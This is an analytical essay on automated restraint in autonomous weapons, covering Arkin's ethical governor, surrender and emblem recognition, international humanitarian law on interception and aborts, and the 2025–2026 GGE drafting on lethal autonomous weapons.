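Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a restraint more complex than a code or a timer. It would check each attack against the laws of war. He proposed the work in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years from the US Army Research Office, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. He called the restraint an ethical governor, after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It is software placed between the part of a robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out. When the robot proposes lethal force, the governor can allow the action, modify it or block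 it.

Arkin argued that a robot could be more restrained than a soldier. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop, and claim self-defence. A robot has no life to defend, so its designers can program it to hold fire in doubtful cases, even if that risks losing the robot.

The governor stores prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition describes a situation in which the robot must not use lethal force, such as when the target is near a cultural landmark or outside the mission's boundaries. An obligation comes from the mission's rules of engagement and describes a target the robot must attack, such as an enemy convoy. The governor keeps rules drawn from the laws of war in long-term memory, where changing them requires permission from two people, and keeps rules for a single mission in short-term memory.

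People must first have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor then allows a shot only if all of these conditions hold:

- The robot's certainty about what the target is, λ, reaches a threshold τ set before the mission.
- No prohibition applies. One is enough to block the shot.
- At least one obligation applies.
- The expected collateral damage is acceptable for a target of that military importance.

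If neither a prohibition nor an obligation applies, the governor holds fire. Requiring an obligation is stricter than ordinary military practice, in which soldiers may attack many targets without being ordered to.

To estimate collateral damage, the software begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries different release points, discards those that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the fewest expected casualties and the least damage to buildings. It then checks a table that limits collateral damage according to the target's grade of military importance: none at grade one, low at grade two, medium at grades three and four, and high at grade five. If the damage exceeds the limit, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack. Because the search ends with the first weapon that passes, the software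 may never try a smaller one that would have done less harm.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) holds that no known ethical governor could perform the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportionate. The table supports this claim. A person has to make the judgements that the law calls for, by grading the target and deciding how much harm each grade justifies, and the software only looks up the result.

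Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype of the governor in simulation, on an unmanned aircraft armed with missiles and guided bombs. They set the aircraft's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario the aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral. The soldiers were inside an approved kill zone, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported which rule had applied.

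In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack itself, and an obligation required it. The governor rejected release points from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building and found one that spared both, though the people in the taxi might still have died. The prototype gave the bomb a 90 per cent chance of destroying such a convoy and the missile only 20 per cent, but the bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet and the missile those within 20 feet.

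The simulations showed that such rules can run as software and that a triggered prohibition stops the shot. They did not test whether a robot can recognise a funeral or tell a soldier from a civilian. Arkin acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the work. The weapon figures and damage limits were hypothetical, and two worked examples cannot give an error rate.

A human operator can override the governor to stop the robot from firing or to make it fire, though making it fire is harder. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the operator has the equivalent of "a big red button that says 'don't shoot'". If the governor blocks a shot and the operator insists, the system gives the reason for the block and requires two people to sign off on the shot. It then notifies military lawyers, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks.

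Critics have raised opposing objections to the design. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how the robot could correctly classify disarmed soldiers, who are legally protected, and civilians who have lost their protection by joining the fighting. A classification error could lead the governor to permit an unlawful killing. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) calls the governor a bottleneck in a weapon that depends on speed, and warns that it might block a wide range of legitimate attacks. Both objections could apply to the same machine, and raising the threshold τ would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

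Although the governor cannot propose an attack, it chose the bomb and the release point in the convoy scenario. Its veto is clearly automated restraint, but the term doesn't fit its choice of weapon well.

### What followed the governor

No armed force is publicly known to have fielded an ethical governor, and Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would use his. The idea has had more success outside weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later version that monitors how a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver treat each other.

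Other researchers have worked on making such rules dependable. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reports that some have used model checking, which mathematically examines a program's possible behaviour, to give guarantees about the ethical decisions of an autonomous aircraft. These guarantees cover the aircraft's reasoning but not the sensors that supply its information.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses rules that set how a machine responds to particular circumstances while it is running. Each rule has a trigger and a response, and may have exceptions. The last exception that applies takes priority, whereas in Arkin's design a single prohibition always does. Exceptions make the rules more flexible, but someone has to put them in the right order.

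Automated restraint on weapons has mostly taken modest forms. Some rifle sights delay a shot until the aim is good, and a proposal called "minimally just AI" would stop weapons from striking people and objects they recognise as protected.

### Recognising a red cross or a surrender

Some automated restraints follow a fixed rule, such as a boundary on a map. The boundary can be wrong, but the officer who draws it can work out beforehand which shots it will block. Other restraints require the machine to recognise something, such as a person surrendering. These depend on the machine's judgement, and nobody can list its decisions in advance.

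Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, reported on a vision system that identifies weapons and vehicles and flags red cross and red crescent symbols. It can also tell whether people are standing, lying down, or raising their hands as if surrendering. A flag on a screen only informs the person deciding whether to fire. The system becomes automated restraint if engineers connect it to the weapon so that a flag blocks the shot.

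Such a block can miss a real surrender or wrongly detect one. Suppose the camera views 1,000 enemy soldiers over a campaign, 100 of whom are surrendering. Software that recognises 90 per cent of surrenders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other soldiers will leave 10 surrendering soldiers unprotected and block lawful shots at 45 who are still fighting. If its designers make it more cautious, and it recognises 98 per cent of surrenders but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others, it will leave 2 unprotected and block lawful shots at 180. No threshold eliminates both errors, because soldiers who are protected can look like soldiers who are fighting. For example, a man lying still may be wounded or taking aim.

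Software trained only on legally protected emblems, such as the red cross, could miss aid workers. These emblems seem easier to recognise because they have a standard shape, but Just Security points out that aid workers often carry their own organisation's logo instead. They also travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, which may look military to a machine.

An enemy can also exploit recognition, for example by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. This is illegal, but it would work against a weapon that never fires on the symbol. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) adds that synthetic media can imitate medical staff or surrendering soldiers. Just Security argues that an enemy's crime does not permit indiscriminate attacks. Even so, an army that expects such tricks will want a way to override the block.

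*A next generation protective emblem* proposes a sign that machines could detect on several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to deter misuse. This would help when a weapon strikes from far away and nobody is close enough to see a painted cross. Some medical ships and aircraft already use light and radio signals to show that they are protected, under rules that states adopted in 1977.

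### The digital emblem

The ICRC is developing an emblem for computers. D'Cunha and Vignati, who work on the project at the ICRC, describe it as an authenticated mark for the digital systems of medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent, such as servers that hold patient records. The emblem would let an attacker's software identify a system as legally protected. Like a painted cross, it would not physically stop an attack, so the attacker would still have to choose to comply.

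The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, started a working group in July 2025. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's draft requirements and assumes that armed forces will usually be the ones checking for emblems that mark protected systems. An attacker will look for an emblem only if the check does not warn the target, so the check has to be undetectable. The attacker also needs to know that the emblem is genuine, so a state or another competent body must authorise it. The owner of a protected system must be able to remove the emblem, because displaying it could attract attacks.

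The ICRC began the operational phase of its digital emblem project in July 2026, and Burkhalter (2026), in *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, reported the unveiling of a prototype. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) notes that the prototype, which ETH Zurich helped to develop, still has to be tested, standardised and validated. Under the working group's current charter, an emblem must identify what it protects by an internet domain name. This suits a hospital's server, but a drone whose camera detects an ambulance has no domain name to look up.

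## How humanitarian law treats interception and restraint

Most targeting rules in international humanitarian law apply only to "attacks". Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines these to include acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". The United States and Israel, which operate many of the best-known interceptors, have not joined the protocol. But as Michael Schmitt and Matthew King wrote in Just Security in 2018, most states and experts regard its rules on distinction and precautions as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

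### Why a defensive purpose gives no exemption

Shells fired by an army defending a town can kill civilians just as the advancing army's can. If the definition of attack excluded defensive fire, the civilians it endangered would lose their protection. Almost every army claims to be defending something, so almost any army could try to use that exclusion.

Self-defence matters a great deal in the separate body of law that governs when a state may resort to force. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. *Defenses*, a Texas Law Review article on systems that protect civilians, explains that force used in self-defence must also be necessary, and proportionate to the threat. The philosopher Frances Kamm has argued that Israel's missile defence system, Iron Dome, weakens its case for using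 force in Gaza, because rockets now put fewer Israelis at risk. *Defenses* accepts that missile defence has some effect of this kind, but cautions that states may invest less in protecting their people if doing so reduces their legal freedom to fight.

Whether a state was right to go to war does not change how its forces must fight. If one country invades another, the ships of both must follow the same rules when they shoot down each other's missiles. The word "attack" also means different things in the law on going to war and the law on how wars are fought. An "armed attack" under the UN Charter gives a state the right to defend itself, whereas an "attack" under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I can be a single burst from the defender's gun.

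### Is shooting down a missile an attack?

On the ICRC's reasoning, intercepting an enemy missile with an autonomous weapon is an attack. Strikes by autonomous weapons are acts of violence, so every one of them must comply with the rules on attacks. The ICRC also counts enemy missiles among military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in their own character. The interception is still an attack if the crew only wanted to save its ship. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a worked legal example from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, rejects the idea that an attack requires a motive to cause harm. Someone only has to launch a violent act consciously, knowing what its effects will be.

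The argument against treating interception as an attack is that a missile has no crew, the enemy has already given it up, and it will destroy itself within seconds whatever the defender does. CCDCOE notes that lawyers understand attacks as violence against the opposing side's military forces, and a missile in its last seconds of flight is at most a marginal part of those. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg stress that intercepting a rocket causes no enemy casualties, which in their view makes Iron Dome more like a bunker than a landmine.

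One of CCDCOE's hypothetical cases gives this argument some support. A state hacks into a missile heading for it, the two sides struggle for control, and the missile crashes in a neighbourhood in the hacking state. CCDCOE concludes that the hack was not an attack, because the hacking state did not direct force against its adversary. A gun crew that brings down a missile over its own city also harms only its own people, but the crew aims at the enemy's missile and destroys it, whereas the hackers only tried to steer it.

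The ICRC's reading, that shooting at a missile is an attack, is the better one. Article 49 does not require a human target, and an air strike on an empty ammunition depot is plainly an attack. The opposing reading would also weaken the duty to verify targets. A crew cannot be certain that the object on its radar is a missile, yet the duty would apply only if the crew had misidentified it, when verification could no longer prevent the mistake.

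Under Article 49(3), these rules cover warfare that may affect civilians on land, so they may not apply when a ship's gun shoots down a missile far from any coast. Customary law, however, has similar rules for war at sea.

Lawyers also disagree about when an automated attack begins and how many attacks a single activation involves. The ICRC treats each engagement of a particular object as a separate attack, even if the weapon fires at it several times. It says each attack begins when a person activates the system, because nobody intervenes after that and people can make the legal assessment only beforehand. According to Block, a scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, Iron Dome intercepted more than 1,000 rockets in the campaigns of 2012 and 2014. If it did so automatically, the ICRC would count more than 1,000 attacks, each beginning when someone switched on a missile battery.

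For an interceptor, the rule of distinction mostly requires identifying the target correctly, because a real missile is always a lawful target. The rules on proportionality and precautions protect the people below the interception.

Even if lawyers rejected the ICRC's reading, Article 57(1) would still require the crew to take constant care to spare civilians, because it covers all military operations. CCDCOE takes that term to include any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. But the crew would not have to follow the proportionality rule, which applies only to attacks, or most of the detailed precautions.

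### Debris over a town

Suppose a cruise missile is crossing a suburb, and a battery can hit it only there. If it does, there is a one in ten chance that the warhead will fall into a busy street and kill 20 people, so the expected number of civilian deaths is two. The figures are invented, and only the missile's destination changes from row to row.

| Where the missile is heading | Expected loss if nobody fires | Expected civilian deaths from debris | What the interception gains |
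|---|---|---|---|
| An air base | 30 soldiers and four aircraft | 2 | Soldiers and aircraft saved |
| An apartment block | 40 civilians | 2 | Civilians saved, if these count as a military advantage |
| Open ground | Nothing | 2 | Almost nothing |

Under the proportionality rule, the commander compares the civilian harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage" of the interception. This includes reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as harm to patients if wreckage cuts a hospital's power supply.

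If the rocket is heading for the air base, the commander could probably fire. Schmitt and King, discussing attackers who divert their own bombs, argue that saving friendly soldiers is a military advantage and that simply comparing numbers cannot settle the matter. Their reasoning seems to also cover soldiers saved by an interceptor. If the rocket is heading for open ground, firing gains nothing that could justify two expected deaths. Iron Dome lets such rockets fall to save interceptors, which also keeps it within the law.

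Firing in the apartment block case makes sense intuitively because it would save 38 lives on balance, but it is hard to justify legally. Adil Haque, replying to Schmitt and King in Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*, stresses that the proportionality rule is not a general balancing of good and bad results. Only military advantage can offset civilian harm, so if an attack brings no military advantage, nothing can offset the harm it does to civilians. Read literally, this would forbid the interception.

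Lawyers could avoid that result by holding that destroying an enemy weapon is always a military advantage. *Defenses* reports that Schmitt and John Merriam argued this about rocket launchers, which they considered worth destroying however good the defences against the rockets were. The argument makes sense for a launcher because it can fire again. It doesn't extend to a missile 20 seconds from impact, because destroying that missile protects only whatever it was about to hit.

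The defender's civilians could also count as part of the military advantage. *Defenses* takes this view of soldiers who fire at militants aiming at civilians, and treats the immediate protection of those civilians as the advantage of the shot. An army could use the same argument to excuse heavy civilian losses on the enemy's side, by citing everyone at home whom a distant strike might one day protect. The requirement that the advantage be "concrete and direct" limits this, since the ICRC reads those words as excluding speculative gains. Protecting the suburb from a missile already over it easily meets that standard.

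Haque's own solution, again for attackers who divert their missiles, is that someone who acts solely to spare civilians seeks no advantage over the adversary, so the act is not a new attack. The person's remaining duty is to keep civilian harm as low as possible. This would permit the interception. But firing the same gun would then count as an attack if the missile was heading for the air base and not if it was heading for the apartments, and the crew may not know where it is heading.

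The simplest answer is to count the rescued civilians as an advantage, but this is not settled law. *Defenses* found that scholars had paid little attention to how threats to the attacker's own civilians affect the calculation.

Precautions can reduce the harm that the commander has to weigh. If the battery could hit a missile flying at 250 m/s ten seconds earlier, the missile would come down 2.5 km farther back, perhaps over farmland. Article 57 then favours the earlier shot unless it brings a military disadvantage, and firing early usually helps militarily because it leaves time for another shot. If only some of a gun's rounds destroy themselves in the air, the crew should keep those for firing over houses. Nobody can work this out during the engagement, so the commander has to decide beforehand in which sectors and at what heights the system may fire.

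The people endangered by wreckage from an interception are usually the defender's own. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg observe that IHL focuses on what each side does to the other and has far fewer rules on how a state treats its own people. Human rights law fills part of this gap. CCDCOE concludes that a state may violate its residents' right to life if it hacks into an incoming missile without being sure it can control it, and people die as a result. Van Benthem suggests in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) that falling debris may also engage the state's duty to protect life.

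A missile that the defenders jam or deceive still lands somewhere. Van Benthem and the CCDCOE both regard deliberately sending it back towards the enemy as an attack by the defenders. Turning a missile onto an enemy suburb would therefore be unlawful even if it saved a suburb at home.

### Protecting one's own civilians

Article 58 deals with the defender's duties to its own population. "To the maximum extent feasible", each side must try to move civilians away from military objectives, avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions to protect civilians under its control.

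It is unclear whether this obliges a state that has interceptors to use them. Lawyers have traditionally applied the article to preparations such as shelters. CCDCOE argues that the wording can also cover steps taken after the enemy has fired, especially as technology makes more such steps possible. *Defenses*, by contrast, calls the duty weak. During the negotiations, several delegations insisted that the article should leave states free to organise their national defence, and the ICRC assumed in its official commentary that states had an interest in protecting their own people anyway. A commander with interceptors to spare who let a missile hit a full apartment block would still struggle to defend that choice. It would be much easier to defend if only four interceptors were left and ten missiles were on the way, because shortages affect what is feasible.

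The duty to keep military objectives away from towns is hard to apply to air defence, because a battery may have to stand near the town it protects. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg warn that if an Iron Dome battery is a military objective, this duty would count against placing it near the people it protects. The enemy could also lawfully attack it, and could treat the deaths of nearby civilians as incidental harm unless they were excessive.

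They argue that the battery is not a military objective. The legal definition covers objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and a system built to save civilians from unlawful rocket fire, they say, does not normally do so. They acknowledge that the ICRC's commentary includes in this definition everything the armed forces use directly. They distinguish the Patriot batteries that protected Kuwait's population in 2003 from those that guarded troops. They would like the law to treat Iron Dome as civil defence, which has special protection under Articles 61 to 67.

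This is hard to reconcile with the treaty. Article 61 lists civil defence tasks such as giving warnings, running shelters, rescuing people and fighting fires, but none that involve shooting. Article 65 lets civil defence workers carry light individual weapons to keep order or defend themselves, but a missile battery is far heavier than that. Iron Dome also protects any army camps and airfields within its range. Article 58 offers a less drastic solution to the siting problem, because it requires states to keep batteries out of populated areas only as far as feasible. An army may put a battery near a town if it has to, but it should choose a field on the outskirts over a school playground.

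Richemond-Barak and Feinberg also argue that the law should encourage such systems because they save lives on both sides. By their figures, Israel's Gaza operation that began in December 2008, before it had Iron Dome, caused 376 Palestinian civilian casualties, and its 2014 operation caused 1,283. They emphasise that casualties per rocket fired fell. But Hamas fired many more rockets in 2014, so the ratio could fall even as casualties rose, and the lower ratio is therefore weak evidence that interception protected anyone in Gaza.

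### Calling off an attack automatically

Locking a gun to keep it from firing is not an act of violence, so it is not an attack under humanitarian law. The rules on attacks are still relevant to the lock because they govern the shot it blocks or allows.

Article 57(2)(b) requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC concludes that the existence of technical features such as self-deactivation or a sensor-based fuse is not enough to discharge the duty to take precautions. Instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own either, because people must keep gathering information and stay ready to stop the attack, as far as feasible. The same limit applies to an automatic abort, which is in effect an instruction issued in advance.

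An automatic abort can cancel an attack, but the commander must still keep watching where possible. For example, a missile may be designed to turn away if its camera recognises a bus. If the software misses a bus that the operator can see on a screen, the operator has to stop the attack. If nobody can watch, the automatic abort may be the only feasible precaution during the flight, but the commander should have considered beforehand whether another weapon would let someone watch. The ICRC holds that a weapon's speed does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible.

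American experience with human-controlled aborts is a reason for caution. Aircrews sometimes steer a laser-guided bomb or missile away from its target, which they call a "shift cold". Schmitt and King explain that the weapon may be in flight for less than 30 seconds or more than a minute. In that time the crew needs a clear live picture, a decision from someone with the authority to abort, and enough flight time left for the weapon to turn. Under US doctrine, aborting after launch is a last resort, and planners should not offer it to commanders as a way to reduce civilian harm. A commander who approved a doubtful strike because software might abort it would be ignoring that advice.

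The diverted weapon also has to land somewhere, and lawyers disagree about how to classify this:

- Schmitt and King see it as a continuation of the original attack. Otherwise, they argue, a crew would commit a war crime by steering a bomb from a crowded area to an emptier one.
- Haque objects that the same reasoning would excuse a crew that redirected a missile at a beloved cultural leader. For Haque, a diversion made solely to spare civilians ends the attack and does not begin another.
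- CCDCOE holds that a diversion can cancel one attack and begin a new one. On this view, a crew that steers a missile away from a family home and into an empty car park appears to have attacked a civilian object unlawfully, even though the law required it to abandon the first target.

CCDCOE admits that its conclusion is undesirable and suggests looking for a legal defence for such a crew. Engineers who program a missile to divert itself face the same problem. Whoever picks the fallback point should choose a place where the fewest people could be hurt. A lock that acts before firing avoids the problem because no weapon is in the air.

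### When a restraint becomes compulsory

The duty to take feasible precautions extends to the choice of weapons and methods. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account.

This rule can require an army to use a restraint it already has. The ICRC compares two autonomous weapons, one that an operator can stop quickly and one that nobody can stop, and argues that the law may sometimes require an army to use the first. Similarly, Schmitt and King find it difficult to argue that a crew has no duty to divert a bomb that would otherwise cause excessive harm, if the crew can divert it and knows of a much safer place for it to land.

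The same reasoning applies to a no-fire zone in a gun's software. A crew firing near a hospital would need a good reason to leave the zone switched off, such as jamming that had shifted it away from the hospital. A record of the software wrongly blocking shots in close combat might also be a good reason, because soldiers' safety affects which precautions are feasible. However, the rule governs the choice among available means, so it gives little support to a claim that every army must buy the weapon on the market that is safest for civilians.

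Autonomous weapons that target people might be lawful to use only if they have an automated restraint. IHL forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that an army may break this rule if it uses autonomous weapons that cannot recognise a surrendering or unconscious soldier, especially if it uses them in swarms. But the ICRC doubts that a machine can reliably interpret a surrender, so adding a detector would not satisfy it. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

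Restraints can also create new dangers. For example, an enemy could hack the radio link that lets an operator abort a missile. CCDCOE suggests that feasible precautions could include protecting a missile's controls against intrusion, but it knows of no explicit state practice that supports such a duty.

### Legal review

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

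Richemond-Barak and Feinberg argue that Iron Dome needs no such review. They do not consider it a weapon and compare it to a baseball bat that a man raises to block a ball thrown at his head. They say that even if it were a weapon, it would need no review because its components are already lawful, just as armed drones needed none because they carried missiles already in service. They add that Iron Dome would pass a review anyway.

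However, they concede in a footnote that IHL does not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons. Their argument about components also overlooks the software that determines when Iron Dome fires, which is the newest part of the system and the part a reviewer would most want to test. The review should be quick if the system is as harmless as they believe.

A lock is not a weapon by itself, but once engineers connect it to a gun, it affects when and where the gun fires. A reviewer therefore has to assess the two together in their normal or expected use. If the gun would be lawful in all its expected uses without the lock, its lawfulness depends little on the lock. If it would be lawful near towns only because the lock keeps it from firing into them, the reviewer needs to know how often the lock fails.

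A software update can make a new legal review necessary. According to the ICRC, a state must repeat the review when a modification changes a weapon's function or effects. Retuning a surrender detector so that it raises fewer false alarms but misses more surrenders would therefore require a new review, even if the gun itself were unchanged. Restraints that keep learning during use are harder to review, because nobody can know in advance which shots they will later allow.

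All this assumes that states carry out reviews. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg note that few states have a review procedure, and that those that do seldom disclose how it works.

### Whether the law already requires a human judgement

The ICRC bases its positions on interception and restraint on its view that a person must judge whether an attack is lawful. It points out that IHL addresses some duties expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines can carry out technical tasks, but a person must assess in context whether an object is a military objective, and remains accountable for that assessment. The GGE agreed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to using autonomous weapons lawfully. Block recalls that the ICRC had already warned in its 1987 commentary on the protocol that advanced sensor-based technology on the battlefield could have disastrous consequences.

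Other lawyers think the existing rules are sufficient. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with IHL because its rules require human judgement. Schmitt replied that the argument rested on unfounded assumptions about the systems, as Richemond-Barak and Feinberg recount, and classified Iron Dome, Aegis and Patriot as human-supervised weapons. The case for relying on existing law is that a commander who switches on such a weapon is already exercising judgement. The ban on indiscriminate attacks already forbids switching it on if the commander cannot tell what it will hit, and a further rule is not obviously needed when the commander can tell and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

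The two sides disagree less about interception than this suggests. The ICRC also holds that the legal assessment is made when the system is activated, and does not read existing law as requiring a person to approve every shot. It considers military objectives by nature, such as missiles, the least risky targets for autonomous weapons because their legal status seldom changes. An enemy rocket will still be a lawful target an hour after the commander activates the system, whereas a truck may by then be carrying refugees. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, which is one reason it wants a treaty.

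For interceptors, it is harder to say how long a single assessment remains valid. A commander who knows the flight schedules and where people are sheltering can judge an hour of automatic fire over one town reasonably well. That assessment would be much less reliable if the battery stayed in automatic mode for a month, but neither Article 49 nor Article 57 sets a time limit.

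## Whether treaty proposals and military policies cover defensive systems

A new treaty could set the time limit that existing law lacks, but only for the weapons its definition covers. Negotiators who want to allow defensive systems, such as a ship's gun or a missile battery, can exclude them from the definition, so that none of the treaty's new rules apply to them. Or they can include these systems and permit them under conditions, such as a limit on how long a crew may leave them in automatic mode.

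The ship's gun stays legal whether the treaty covers it or excludes it. The choice matters once somebody puts the gun to a new use, such as mounting it on a truck to guard a city street. If the treaty covers the gun, the treaty's conditions apply there too, but if it excludes that type of gun, the crew has to follow only the general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL).

### The draft of December 2025

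The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva worked for three years on a draft that its chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still fits this description if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, or if it is used in a way that kills nobody, for example to destroy objects. The draft added that states might later modify the description, and it mentioned "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

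Phalanx, the US Navy's short-range gun, fits this description when its crew puts it in automatic mode. The computer selects an incoming missile and fires at it, and the crew has only set parameters such as limits on the target's speed. So the December draft covered defensive systems and left it to later negotiators to exclude some of them, without specifying which.

The same draft listed measures that states should take to ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control. The table compares these measures with what a ship's gun already allows.

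| Measure in the December draft | A ship's gun in automatic mode |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | The captain decides when to switch the mode on, and can make the assessment then |
| Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Speed limits, short range and a small magazine provide some of these; the captain has to set the duration |
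| No significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself | The crew sets the speed limits by hand |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | An operator can override the gun, though perhaps too late for a particular shot |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | The gun covers the waters around the ship and fires mainly at missiles |

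A navy could meet most of these requirements without buying new equipment. They would be more restrictive for a crew that wanted to leave a long-range missile battery in automatic mode over a city for a month. The list also includes a self-destruct mechanism, which is a form of automated restraint, as one way to ensure human control.

### Targets chosen in advance

By June 2026 the chair had added an exception to the description, excluding a system when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood the exception as meant to spare fire-and-forget weapons, such as a missile that homes in by itself on a tank the pilot has picked. Norway called the June version a marked step back, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the GGE's meeting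 on the morning of 31 August.

The words "group of targets" could have determined whether the description covers most air defence. A captain might argue that all the missiles approaching the ship in the next hour are a group that the captain has chosen. If that argument worked, the description would exclude almost all automatic interception, along with many weapons that search for tanks.

The ICRC warned that "group of targets" could mean a whole class, so that a weapon sent to find any tank in an area would escape the rules. It asked for "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan made a similar argument, noting that military officers usually define a group by its characteristics. The draft already said that setting characteristics does not take a weapon out of the description. Pakistan argued that if a group defined by characteristics counted as a specific group, the exception would undo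 that rule and the description would cover very little.

The chair kept "specific group of targets" rather than adopt the ICRC's wording, "group of specific targets". In his view, the ICRC's phrase just means several specific targets, which would make the word "group" pointless.

Brazil worried instead that a loitering munition may circle for hours or days before it finds the particular target its operator chose, and that civilians may have moved close to the target by then. Brazil proposed that the exception apply only if the operator also determines the time and circumstances of the engagement. Ireland agreed that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon remains in operation.

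That afternoon the chair offered a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement". Several delegations objected, according to the United Nations transcript. Singapore pointed out that nobody who launches a missile or torpedo at a moving target can know exactly when it will hit. Britain preferred "circumstances", because the precise moment of engagement is also unknown for mines, loitering munitions and guided munitions already in service. Türkiye complained that the exception would now have two tests instead of one, so fewer weapons would qualify. Pakistan liked the addition for the same reason and called it the most important improvement in the text.

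Under the chair's wording, an engagement by Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, could have counted as one by an autonomous weapon even though a person had approved it, because the operator may approve a particular target while the software calculates when to fire. Britain's word "circumstances" would cause less trouble here, since the officer on duty knows what is flying nearby when approving the shot.

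### Paragraph 25 as adopted

The GGE adopted its report by consensus, with 4 September 2026 as the formal date. The meeting ran past midnight after the chair proposed stopping the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it ended in the early hours of 5 September.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, a lawyer at the University of Exeter, quotes the opening of paragraph 25. The paragraph covers weapons combined with technological components that, "operating together", are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

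Under subparagraph (a), as delegates debated it in the final week, a weapon meets the description even though a human being "designs, programs, or otherwise determines a set of potential targets", but not when the personnel responsible for the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Under subparagraph (b), a weapon still meets the description when somebody uses it only to injure people or damage objects. Subparagraph (c) allows later changes to the description. During the August debate, Pakistan and Sweden read it as allowing states to include certain types of system as well as exclude them, whereas the December draft had mentioned only exclusion.

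Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the GGE understood these provisions. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. A system's design purpose and primary function make no difference. The GGE had considered proposals based on purpose and function but not adopted them.

He also explained that the people responsible for the attack must have determined a specific group of targets themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects in it to strike, the system still fits the description. The ICRC and Pakistan therefore got much of the meaning they wanted, though not the wording. The recorded understandings cover targets but do not mention timing.

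An oral statement by a chair carries less weight than agreed text, and states can respond with their own interpretations, as Türkiye did minutes later. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. It also read the report as allowing autonomous functions within human-authorised limits, "including for self-protection and navigation". A navy could cite that interpretation in support of its close-in guns.

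The CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 left the GGE to continue drafting until 2028. Jurist reported that states will not choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until then. For now, paragraph 25 is a working description that the GGE may still rewrite.

### The ship's gun under paragraph 25

Phalanx combines a radar, a computer and a gun. In automatic mode it finds a missile, selects it and fires. A sailor may be watching, ready to override it, but a sailor who lets the engagement run has not intervened. Because the test is what the system can do, Phalanx meets this part of the description even when the crew keeps it in manual mode.

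The wording about loss of life is harder to apply to Phalanx. Missiles have no crew, but Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats and helicopters, which carry people. On the chair's reading, that capability is enough to meet the wording, even if the navy bought the gun to stop missiles.

The exception doesn't cover the gun in automatic mode either. A captain who sets speed limits and switches the gun on has described a category of fast, approaching objects, and the computer decides which of them to shoot. The exception does apply if an officer instead picks out two missiles on the screen and orders the gun to engage them, because the officer has then determined a specific group.

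The same gun can therefore fall inside the description and outside it on the same day, because the opening of paragraph 25 describes what a weapon can do, while the exception describes how people use it on a given occasion. This complicates treaty drafting. A test based on use could work for rules about how crews operate the gun, but a ban on manufacture would need a test based on capability, because manufacturers don't know how a crew will use it.

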